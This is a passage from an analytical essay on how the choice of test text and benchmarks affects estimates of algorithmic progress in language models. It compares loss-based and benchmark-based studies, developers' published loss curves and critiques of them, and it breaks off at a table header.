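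It is hard to tell how large the error usually is. Several of these papers looked for methods that break the link between loss and ability, so they probably overstate how much a typical change breaks it. The most striking results also come from small models and noisy math tests.

Weighting by token frequency does not always explain the differences. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, the loss on GSM8K answers rose while the average loss fell, so giving mathematical text more weight could have revealed the problem. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the models made almost the same predictions everywhere, so no choice of weights could have separated them. The stacking results could have either cause. Compared with the other models, the stacked models may have predicted reasoning tokens better and other tokens slightly worse, or predicted both about equally well but applied what they learned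 more successfully to new problems. Measuring the loss separately on reasoning text would help distinguish these explanations.

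## How the choice of test text changes estimates of algorithmic progress

Estimating algorithmic progress from loss requires choosing a test corpus, and that choice implicitly sets how much weight each capability gets. Researchers have mostly chosen text for convenience, either because many older models already had results on it or because it came from the same corpus as their training text. None of the best-known estimates gives reasoning much weight.

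### Wikipedia and newspaper articles

Ho and colleagues needed test text that researchers had used for a decade, to compare old models with new ones. They chose WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which share a test set of Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text. They gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. About 231 of these had the figures the method requires: perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and size of the training dataset.

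"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" fitted around 90 versions of its scaling law and judged each by how well it predicted results left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3). The paper extrapolated the trend to a gain of roughly 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023, although it found no gain as large as 10,000 times in its data.

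The weights here come from edited English prose, which contains little code and few worked solutions. The usual Penn Treebank vocabulary has only about 10,000 words, so rare words hardly count. In MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, a news article about the study, Anson Ho said the approach doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and math.

We can't tell from the data whether progress was faster on one text than another, because a version of the law with a separate rate for each dataset predicted the left-out results as well as the preferred version, which has a single rate. Ho and colleagues kept the single rate because it needed fewer constants and was easier to interpret. Even if the rates clearly matched across datasets, that would be little evidence about reasoning, since all the datasets consist of similar prose.

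Training data can also distort the estimate. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on different datasets of the same size. Including Wikipedia and other high-quality text lowered perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this one change lowered it as much as almost four years of progress would. They expect the effect on their overall result to be minor, because it should concern only a few models, such as GPT-2, from before developers routinely included Wikipedia.

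### Web text for both training and testing

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses new training runs instead of published results. The researchers trained models with roughly 1.6 to 29 million parameters on C4 and measured their loss on 500,000 held-out C4 tokens. Using the same corpus for training and testing removes the Wikipedia problem, but the loss then weights capabilities entirely by token frequency in C4.

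At a loss of 5.3, all the innovations the researchers tested gave a combined multiplier of only 7.9 over an LSTM. Adding other papers' estimates for mixtures of experts, better datasets and better tokenizers raised the total to about 76. The researchers then extrapolated their scaling curves to the compute of a large 2023 training run and got a multiplier of 3,360, or about 2.1 times a year. Most of this gain comes from the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The extrapolation is fragile, because changing the gap between the two scaling exponents by 25% in either direction gives multipliers from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves still match the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations.

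A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200, so the models had learned little beyond common words and phrases. If networks learn skills in order of frequency, we can learn almost nothing about rarer skills from a comparison at this level. The models also processed text in sequences of only 128 tokens, so they couldn't use anything from the previous page to make a prediction. Ho and colleagues had warned that tests with longer contexts might show a larger benefit from the transformer. They roughly estimated that longer contexts may have lowered loss each year by 10–60% as much as algorithmic progress did. The length of the test passages can therefore affect estimates of progress, as well as their subject.

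The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024, also uses web text. Contestants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with up to about 124 million active parameters, on FineWeb. The record goes to whoever reaches a validation loss of 3.28 in the least time on eight H100 chips. Since the data stay fixed, the competition measures improvements in methods alone. These improvements have cut the number of training operations by a factor of roughly 30, or about 1.6 per year if the starting recipe counts as a 2019 method.

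Speedrun contestants also use loss on web text to choose methods, keeping a change if it helps the model reach 3.28 sooner, whatever its other effects. In the earlier example with 1% reasoning text, tripling the efficiency of learning to reason saved only 2% of the compute, so a contestant could easily overlook such a change. A design that was much worse at recall, like some of those Arora and colleagues tested, could still set a record if it were fast enough.

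### One recipe measured on three texts

These estimates all use general prose, so they can't show how much a different text would have changed the result. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the coding-model company Magic, compares results on three held-out texts. Magic trained models with its current recipe at four scales, from about 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations, and fitted a scaling law to their bits per byte on each text. It then used the curves to calculate how much compute the recipe would need to match each of four open base models. The table gives the resulting compute multipliers.

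| Open base model | Private code | Research papers | Math reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29 | 24 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 | 45 | 127 |
| Kimi K2 | 31 | 41 | 58 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47 | 35 | 15 |

Magic was measuring its own product on test texts it chose, and it designed its training data mainly for coding and AI research. An outside firm, Fireworks, checked the probabilities for the open models. The comparison between texts is more trustworthy than the size of any one multiplier, because many errors, such as a wrong figure for an open model's training compute, would affect all three columns equally.

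Magic claims "more than 10 times" in its headline, and in its opening it claims to match DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. The figure of 50 fits code and research papers. On math reasoning, the same two recipes give 127, and a comparison with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra gives 15. Each figure would accurately report Magic's measurements, but they differ by more than a factor of eight.

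An average over all three texts would depend on how much reasoning text it included. The next table combines the multipliers using the earlier approximation, a geometric mean weighted by each text's share of the reducible loss. Code and research papers equally split the weight not given to reasoning.

| Open base model | 1% reasoning | One third reasoning | 50% reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27 | 37 | 44 |
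| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47 | 65 | 77 |
| Kimi K2 | 36 | 42 | 45 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 40 | 29 | 25 |

As the weight on reasoning rises, Magic's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro grows and its lead over Nemotron shrinks. A lower number means a more efficient recipe. Of the four open models, Nemotron has the third most efficient recipe when reasoning gets 1% of the weight and the most efficient when it gets one-third. It overtakes DeepSeek V4 Flash at a weight of about 22%.

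The raw losses give a different ranking because they don't adjust for the compute each model used. DeepSeek V4 Pro is slightly ahead of Nemotron on code (0.202 bits per byte against 0.203) and research papers (0.404 against 0.406), but Nemotron is well ahead on math reasoning (0.619 against 0.678). When both are measured against Magic's curves, NVIDIA's recipe is about as efficient as DeepSeek's on code, 1.3 times as efficient on research papers and 8.5 times as efficient on math reasoning.

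Nemotron's advantage may have more to do with the type of text than with mathematics. Magic also divided its research papers by subject, and on the mathematics papers its multiplier is 21 against DeepSeek V4 Pro and 22 against Nemotron, so NVIDIA's recipe has no advantage there. The reasoning test consists of step-by-step solutions to private problems. Magic generated the solutions with another model, Kimi K3, and kept those with correct answers. A model trained on many similar solutions would find their wording easy to predict. NVIDIA (2026) describes using high-quality data to improve the model's accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. Loss on such text also covers every word of a solution, including the routine phrases between the difficult steps.

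The multiplier varies widely even within one category. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, it is 45 for research papers overall, but 120 for computer science, 48 for engineering, 29 for physics and 21 for mathematics. These differences partly reflect Magic's priorities. The company tracks 167 domains, including local news and sports, which it deliberately gave less attention, to see how much its emphasis on coding hurts performance elsewhere.

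Some of the smaller differences are probably meaningless. Magic's largest run used about ten times the compute of its second-largest, but its loss on code was only 0.008 bits per byte lower. An error of 0.001 could therefore change a multiplier on code by as much as a third, and the four open models are all within 0.004 of one another. Schaeffer and Koyejo showed that bits per byte also depends somewhat on the tokenizer. The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron on math reasoning is far larger, at 0.059, which is about as much as Magic's loss there fell with its last tenfold increase in compute.

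Developers seldom publish this much detail about their multipliers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that the rumoured tenfold annual gains are ordinary compute multipliers, which AI companies calculate at the scale of their newest model. In Davidson's invented example, the multiplier is about 3 when calculated at that scale and 2.5 at the old model's scale. Magic's results suggest that the choice of text can change a multiplier much more than the choice of scale does, so a rumoured multiplier is hard to interpret without knowing which text, or which tests, the company used.

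### The best model size depends on the text

The choice of test text affects how developers build models as well as how they score them. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) asked whether the best split of compute between model size and training data is the same for every skill. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and measured loss on the correct answers to 19 sets of knowledge questions and coding tasks. They used code as a stand-in for reasoning, which they found too hard to define.

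At a fixed compute budget, larger models trained on less text did better on knowledge questions, while smaller models trained on more text did better on code. The training mix explained part of the difference, because it contained about three times as much knowledge-rich text as code. But some difference remained when Roberts and colleagues compared the two skills at equal shares of relevant training data. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code and so take up more parameters.

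They also compared three validation sets: FineWeb, its educational subset FineWeb-Edu, and The Stack, a collection of code. For their usual training mix, the best model size differed by more than 30% between these sets at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at the three largest. With some other mixes, the difference reached almost 50%.

A poor choice of model size has little direct effect on a compute multiplier, because loss changes little near the best size. By the refitted Chinchilla constants, training a model 30% too large for its compute budget wastes about 2.5% of the compute, and training one 50% too large wastes about 6%. Magic's results differ by far more than this, so model size can't explain the differences.

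Roberts and colleagues also found a more serious problem for estimates of progress, which is that none of the validation sets reflected both knowledge and coding skill. As they replaced knowledge-rich text with code in the training mix, loss rose steadily on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu and fell steadily on The Stack. A developer who judged the mix by its loss on web text would conclude that every addition of code made the model worse, even as it improved at coding.

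### Why loss is a poor judge of better data

The same difficulty affects any attempt to measure progress in training data by loss on a fixed corpus. Let P be the distribution of the test text and Q that of the training corpus. A model that learned Q perfectly would have a loss on the test text of

H(P) + D(P‖Q).

H(P) is the entropy of the test text, and D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q's probabilities differ from P's. This divergence doesn't depend on how much compute the developer uses. Each training corpus therefore has its own minimum loss on a given test text, and closer resemblance between the two can alone lower that minimum.

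Suppose H(P) is 1.80, and corpora A and B have divergences of 0.05 and 0.15. The minimum losses are then 1.85 for A and 1.95 for B. If a model trained on A reaches 1.94, no amount of compute would let a model trained on B match it, so the compute multiplier for switching from B to A would be infinite. Yet B might be better for teaching mathematics, and its higher divergence might come from containing fewer advertisements.

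Test questions in the training data are an extreme case. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of a mathematics test to web text and trained models with up to 344 million parameters. Models trained with a single copy reached a lower loss than the estimated irreducible loss for training on the clean text. According to the scaling law, no amount of compute could have produced a loss that low without the copy.

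Testing each model on a held-out part of its own training corpus doesn't solve the problem, because some corpora are more predictable than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites fitted values of the irreducible loss for two web corpora, which range from 1.68 to 2.01. That range is more than ten times the loss gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, though some of it reflects uncertainty in the fits. A developer could also lower its model's loss by filling the corpus with repetitive text. The paper includes no experiments on datasets, partly because perplexity is relative to the dataset. Ho and colleagues couldn't separate better data from better use of data, so their 8.4-month estimate includes both.

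Magic reduces the problem by testing on text that developers are unlikely to have trained on, including its own code and private code it acquired from startups. It also removed test documents that closely overlapped with its training data, and it extracted the test text with different software than it used for the training text, since models can learn the quirks of a particular program. To test knowledge of important documents that it wanted to keep in the training data, it had another company's model reword or summarise them. These steps make memorisation less of a concern, but they don't remove D(P‖Q), because a corpus can resemble private code in style without containing any of it.

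### Estimates from benchmarks

For this reason, Patel and Han used benchmarks instead of loss on a fixed dataset in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They chose a published model recipe and a public corpus to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with combinations of recipe and corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

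With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, newer data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0 and newer recipes gave 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, since adding a separate effect for each explained 88% of the variance in scores. Their combined multiplier is about 44 over six years, or a factor of 1.9 per year.

These figures describe very small models. By the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations suit a model with about 300 million parameters, and Chinchilla used nearly 60,000 times as much compute. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less at larger scales. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs, but a large model can absorb much more of it. Strict filtering may also leave so little text that a large model has to repeat it many times. They also argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training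 runs possible, which a test at a small fixed budget can't measure.

Some evidence suggests that small experiments can help predict which corpus will be best for training a larger model. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models on 25 corpora and compared ways of making this prediction from small-scale results. Ranking the corpora at one small model size, such as 150 million parameters, was a strong baseline. But the largest models had only 1 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the largest training runs.

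Patel and Han also used a narrow set of tasks, ten relatively easy benchmarks that were mostly multiple-choice. Kim and colleagues had shown that training on documents whose words match a set of benchmarks can raise scores on those benchmarks considerably and hardly affect others. Some of the multiplier of 12 may therefore come from newer corpora that resemble these tests more closely, intentionally or not. Data's share could be larger or smaller if measured on hard mathematics or long programming tasks.

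*Training on the Test Task* (2024) found a similar problem in 53 released base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU than older models and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task-specific examples, and the gaps shrank to about half a point. The newer models had apparently trained more on these types of questions, and an estimate of algorithmic progress based on the original scores would have included the effect of that extra training.

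Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many more tests: 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method, which Epoch AI also uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index, gives each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. To estimate algorithmic progress, the researchers assumed that capability rises by k for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. At equal compute, capability rose by 0.297 a year, and their average k was 0.168, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

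The uncertainty is very large. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models, which gave annual gains of 5, 4 and 20 times, and the full range runs from 1 to 50 times. Their benchmarks also have implicit weights. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, and they believe that their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Loss on web text gives those abilities too little weight for most purposes, but a collection of benchmarks can easily give them too much.

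The table compares the estimates as gains per year.

| Estimate | What sets the weights | Gain per year | Includes better data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Wikipedia and newspaper text | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | Yes |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | C4 web text | 2.1 | No |
| NanoGPT speedrun | FineWeb web text | 1.6 | No |
| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks | 1.9 | Yes |
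| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 38 benchmarks | 6 (1 to 50) | Yes, and post-training |

These differences can't be attributed to the weights alone, because the studies also cover different years and scales of compute. Most of the central estimates fall well within the interval that Ho and colleagues gave in 2024. The highest estimate also counts post-training.

### Which way the error runs

Critics of loss often assume that an average over common text understates progress in reasoning. The approximation behind the earlier examples shows when this is true. Let m_r be a method's multiplier on reasoning text, m_o its multiplier on everything else, and s the share of the reducible loss that comes from reasoning. The measured multiplier M then satisfies

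M/m_r ≈ (m_o/m_r)^(1−s).

M is too low as an estimate of progress in reasoning if the method helps reasoning more than other text, and too high if it helps reasoning less. A small s makes the error larger in either case but doesn't change its direction.

In Magic's measurements, an average dominated by code and research papers would misstate its lead in math reasoning in both directions. Against both DeepSeek models and Kimi K2, Magic's multiplier is higher on math reasoning than on code or research papers, so the average would understate its lead in reasoning. Against Nemotron, the same average would greatly overstate that lead. Loss also erred in both directions in the training experiments, understating the benefit of stacking for math problems and overstating the benefit of adding experts.

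The older estimates probably understate progress for at least some abilities. The largest single advance they cover was the move from LSTMs to transformers, whose attention lets a model retrieve details from much earlier in a text. Arora and colleagues found that a large difference in this ability hardly affects average loss, and passages of 128 tokens leave little to retrieve. But retrieving details is only one part of reasoning, and the historical studies didn't measure loss on worked solutions, so nobody can tell from their results how large the error is.

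Estimates are more likely to understate recent progress, because developers now choose training data with mathematics and code in mind, and loss on web text reflects little of the resulting improvement. Post-training widens the gap because its gains do not appear in pretraining loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about ten times the pretraining compute. Overstatement is most plausible for methods that developers adopted only because they lowered average loss. Some of these may have improved factual recall or the prediction of ordinary prose much more than reasoning.

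## Loss and capability across released models

Whether loss misstates progress in practice depends on what developers change from one model to the next. Released models offer a rough test because they differ in size, training corpus, architecture and tokenizer, and researchers have scored many of them on the same benchmarks. For years this test covered mainly models with public weights, but in late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published previously private loss figures for their own models.

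### Compression and benchmark scores in 2024

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) is the best-known early test of the link between loss and ability across many developers' models. Huang and colleagues measured how well about 30 public base models compressed text, in bits per character, and compared this with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks. The points lay close to a straight line, with a correlation of about −0.95. This is a better fit than the training experiments would suggest, since changing the corpus in those experiments often broke the link.

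Huang and colleagues paired web pages with tests of knowledge, Python code with tests of coding, and mathematics papers with tests of mathematics, and found a close fit between loss and scores for each pair. The overall fit used an average of the three, which gave code and mathematics papers far more weight than they would have in a web corpus. The result is therefore good evidence that loss on suitable text tracks an ability across models from different developers, but weaker evidence that average loss over common text does.

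The models also varied widely in size and quality. Almost any sensible measure can separate a very weak model from a very strong one, and a correlation depends mostly on getting those easy comparisons right. Estimating algorithmic progress requires separating models that are much closer together.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. The table gives some of the values. The later ones come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which transcribed them from the companies' charts. The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the correct tokens.

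| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The typical probability rose by only 11 percentage points in the nearly four years between the first row and the last. Over the same period, models went from writing short functions with frequent mistakes, as GPT-3.5 did, to finishing software projects that would take a person days. Small changes in average loss can evidently accompany large changes in what a product can do, although much of the improvement in capability here came from post-training.

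Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. If so, tracking the compressor is the most direct way to track progress. He also gives practical reasons for tracking perplexity. It summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and may give early warning of abilities that nobody has yet thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage where he expects some of the risks to arise.

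His chart also ties abilities to the levels of loss at which OpenAI's models first had them. One example is solving a problem that forum commenters call "NS", presumably the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) guesses from the chart's labels that the solver was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining run. Such labels describe past models much better than they predict the abilities of future ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted where on the axis each ability would fall. Researchers could use a scaling law to forecast the next model's loss, but they would still have to guess what that model could do.

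A second problem with the labels is that people see an ability only after post-training. A loss level marked "solves this problem" therefore describes a base model combined with a particular method of teaching it to reason. The same base model would probably have failed with the post-training methods of 2023.

### A codebase is a choice of weights

OpenAI's test weights every token in its codebase equally, so an ability counts according to how much it helps predict that code. Code contains many brackets, indents, import statements and variable names repeated from a few lines earlier. A model that gets better at recalling those names will lower its loss noticeably. Getting better at diagnosing diseases or reading contracts will lower it very little, because those subjects come up only incidentally in a software company's code.

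Loss on code partly reflects reasoning. For example, a model may have to work out what a function does to predict the return value in a test. But routine tokens far outnumber these, just as they outnumber the hard steps of an argument in prose. A single company's codebase also covers a far narrower range of text than the 546 domains that Magnusson and colleagues used.

Private code is a reasonable choice because it is unlikely to appear in another company's training data and resembles the work that matters most for speeding up AI research. A company worried about the danger of faster AI research may want an index tilted towards code, but that index would be a poor guide to how fast models are improving at law or biology.

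### METR's analysis of the 2026 acceleration

OpenAI's loss curve bends sharply in February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data, which cover 13 models. They left out the unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year on the first line and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. On these lines, log-perplexity fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November 2026, compared with 0.07 over the previous three years or so.

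The ratio depends a lot on how the trend is fitted, and METR puts the range at roughly four to ten. The first line is the weak part of the fit because it runs through a drop and then a plateau, so its slope matches neither. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by 0.08, more than three years' worth of decline at the fitted rate. After that, the loss hardly moved for a long time, apart from GPT-4.5. Starting the fit at GPT-4 would show an even sharper bend.

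It is also hard to say how much compute or algorithmic progress the fall represents, because compute depends on the reducible loss and nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code. If we borrow the exponent of 0.18 implied by the refitted Chinchilla constants and assume an irreducible loss of 0.50, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take (0.41/0.261)^(1/0.18), or about 12 times the effective compute. With an irreducible loss of 0.70, it would take about 960 times. Raschka says he would like to see the chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would at least show how much of the fall came from using more compute.

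One possible explanation of the bend is that AI models now do much of the research on pretraining and have made it faster. gw prefers a more ordinary one, that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, which is almost exactly when the bend occurs. GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud, long enough for another large training run of three or four months. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

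Anthropic's curve, published on 4 December, gives some support to gw's view. METR's updated analysis says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the difference to the period before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. A company that had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up would show the sharper bend. There may also have been a general acceleration, since Anthropic's pace seems to have increased too.

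### Capability indices bent at other times

If loss tracked the capability of released models closely, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, should have bent upwards in early 2026 too. It didn't, and neither did METR's own capability index. In a late 2026 addition to a 2024 thread in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the slope of the ECI frontier roughly doubled earlier, in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's models were responsible for that change, and the slope of Anthropic's frontier didn't double in a similar way until late 2025.

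OpenAI's models therefore show both kinds of mismatch. Around 2024 their capabilities improved faster while their loss barely changed, and in 2026 their loss fell faster without a visible change in the pace of capability gains. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists several things that changed together in the earlier period: heavier reinforcement learning, more computation spent on each answer, and models writing out their reasoning before answering, none of which base-model loss measures.

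METR suggested a reason for the 2026 mismatch in a research note of 5 December by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich (summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. When a benchmark doesn't limit how much a model can write, its scores depend on both. If OpenAI's progress came mostly from using extra tokens in one period and mostly from better prediction in the next, benchmark scores could climb steadily while the loss curve changed slope. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says its notes get less review than its full reports.

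Some evidence fits the hypothesis. OpenAI reports that as loss falls, its models can complete more tasks without written reasoning, an ability that better prediction alone should improve. Epoch AI also found no acceleration on one benchmark, WeirdML V2, when reasoning models arrived. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning hadn't focused on such restricted conditions, so the benchmark isn't a clean test of the effect of extra tokens. A cleaner test would give every model the same small number of output tokens and check whether its score followed its loss.

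### Ord's objections

Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, raised two doubts about OpenAI's curve. The first is that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) reports this possibility but thinks it unlikely. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. That alone is a limited worry when comparing models, because every model is tested on the same files and an unusually hard file raises all the losses. Errors that favour newer models are more serious, and could arise if, for example, later training data contained code very similar to the held-out files.

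A change of tokenizer could also distort the curve. OpenAI's vocabulary grew from about 100,000 token types for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to about 200,000 for GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer produced 3% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to about 0.877 with the old one. That difference is larger than a year's decline on METR's first line. Such an error would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early curve look too flat. It wouldn't explain the steep fall of 2026 unless OpenAI had since switched to a tokenizer that produces more tokens.

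Ord's second objection is to the choice of text. Developers have focused increasingly on coding, so newer models train on more code, and their loss on code would fall even if they improved at nothing else. This is a practical case of the frequency-weighting problem, because OpenAI's index puts nearly all its weight on the subject developers have focused on most. A fast fall in loss on code could be mistaken for a fast rise in general ability. Measuring the same models' loss on a novel or a legal judgment would help show whether the improvement is general, but OpenAI's chart covers only code.

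### Ivanov's regression on open models

Public weights allow outsiders to test this objection on other models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, posted in November 2026, collected every open reasoning model that had both an ECI score and an available base model, apart from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the hardware. That left 19 models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity on text written after all the models' training data ended, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

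ECI = a + b·L + c·t.

L is the base model's log-perplexity, t is the release date of the finished model, and a, b and c are fitted constants. b measures how ECI changes with loss among models released on the same date, and c measures how much it rises per year among models with the same loss.

The fit explains 90% of the variance in ECI (R² = 0.90). At fixed loss, ECI rises by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. This is about 52% (35% to 75%) of the rate for the frontier of open reasoning models, which rose by about 13.3 points a year. It is 42% of Epoch AI's trend for the frontier as a whole, which is 16.6 points a year.

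To address the point about code, Ivanov repeated the analysis on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous pretraining data), each made from three datasets. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly across models, and the main result hardly changed. Ivanov concludes that measuring on code doesn't matter much, which seems right for comparisons of this kind. The result is a less direct answer to Ord's worry about OpenAI, because OpenAI's training mix may have shifted towards code more sharply than those of the open developers.

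The R² is for loss and date together, so it doesn't show that loss alone explains 90% of the differences. The models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, so many of the comparisons are again easy. Because loss also changes with date and there are only 19 models, the regression has limited power to separate their contributions. Ivanov found that stricter checks, such as using models from a single developer, could shift the estimate more, though it stayed within the error bars.

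The date coefficient measures the effect of anything that raises ECI over time without lowering average loss, not just post-training. Better reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, but a base model would also have the same loss and a higher ECI if it had become better at rare reasoning tokens and slightly worse at common ones, or if it had seen more benchmark-style questions. If frequency weighting conceals progress in reasoning, the 6.9 points include some of that progress. Scoring the base models on reasoning problems before any post-training would help show how much.

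### What agreement between corpora means for the weights

If loss on web pages, code and miscellaneous text all rise and fall together, the weights might seem not to matter. In the extreme case this is exactly right. Let L_r be the loss on reasoning text and L_o the loss on other text, and suppose that L_r = p + q·L_o for every model, with q positive. An index that gives reasoning text a weight of w is then

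w·L_r + (1 − w)·L_o = wp + (wq + 1 − w)·L_o.

This is linear in L_o for every value of w. Every choice of weights would rank the models identically, and a regression like Ivanov's would fit equally well with any of them. The only part of the critics' objection left would be the question of what units to use.

In practice, the losses on two texts are not perfectly correlated, and even a correlation slightly below 1 can leave a sizable part of one loss that the other can't predict. If the correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of the unpredicted part is √(1 − ρ²) times that loss's total standard deviation.

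| Correlation between two losses | Unpredicted part, as a share of the total spread |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 44% |
| 0.95 | 31% |
| 0.98 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 14% |

Suppose loss on reasoning text has a standard deviation of 0.10 nats across a group of models and a correlation of 0.98 with loss on web text. Two models with identical web loss could easily differ by 0.02 nats on reasoning. If the reducible loss is 0.30 nats and the exponent is again 0.18, that gap is equivalent to (0.32/0.30)^(1/0.18), or about 1.4 times the compute. Even with such a high correlation, differences between models can therefore obscure the effect of a typical improvement in method, which may have a compute multiplier of 1.1.

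The strong correlation that Ivanov found is thus compatible with Magic's compute multipliers, which differed several-fold between texts. Most of the spread among the 19 models comes from differences in scale, and scale lowers loss on every corpus. A compute multiplier removes the effect of scale, and the remaining differences between models are the most likely to depend on the corpus.

Each of Ivanov's three mixtures is also an average over naturally occurring text, so it gives most of its weight to routine tokens. Agreement among the mixtures shows that the choice of ordinary text makes little difference, but not that any of them reflects the rare tokens an argument depends on, because none isolates those tokens. The correlations weren't always as strong for the individual datasets inside the mixtures. Averaging datasets cancels out many of their peculiarities, and one of those may be the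 ability a researcher cares about.

The close fit across 19 models from different sources is still some evidence against the claim that loss on code or web text can't be used to distinguish an advanced model from a mediocre one. That claim is strongest where the differences between models are small.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic replied to OpenAI on 4 December with its own loss curve. The reply was written by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws while at OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he doubts that it works as the basis for a limit.

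Anthropic's loss curve falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.225 for an internal model from November 2026. These losses can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.7 to 1.0 because the two companies used different test sets. Kaplan also gives scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI. The table lists the loss and AECI score for ten models, both taken from 凤凰网's transcription of the charts.

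| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
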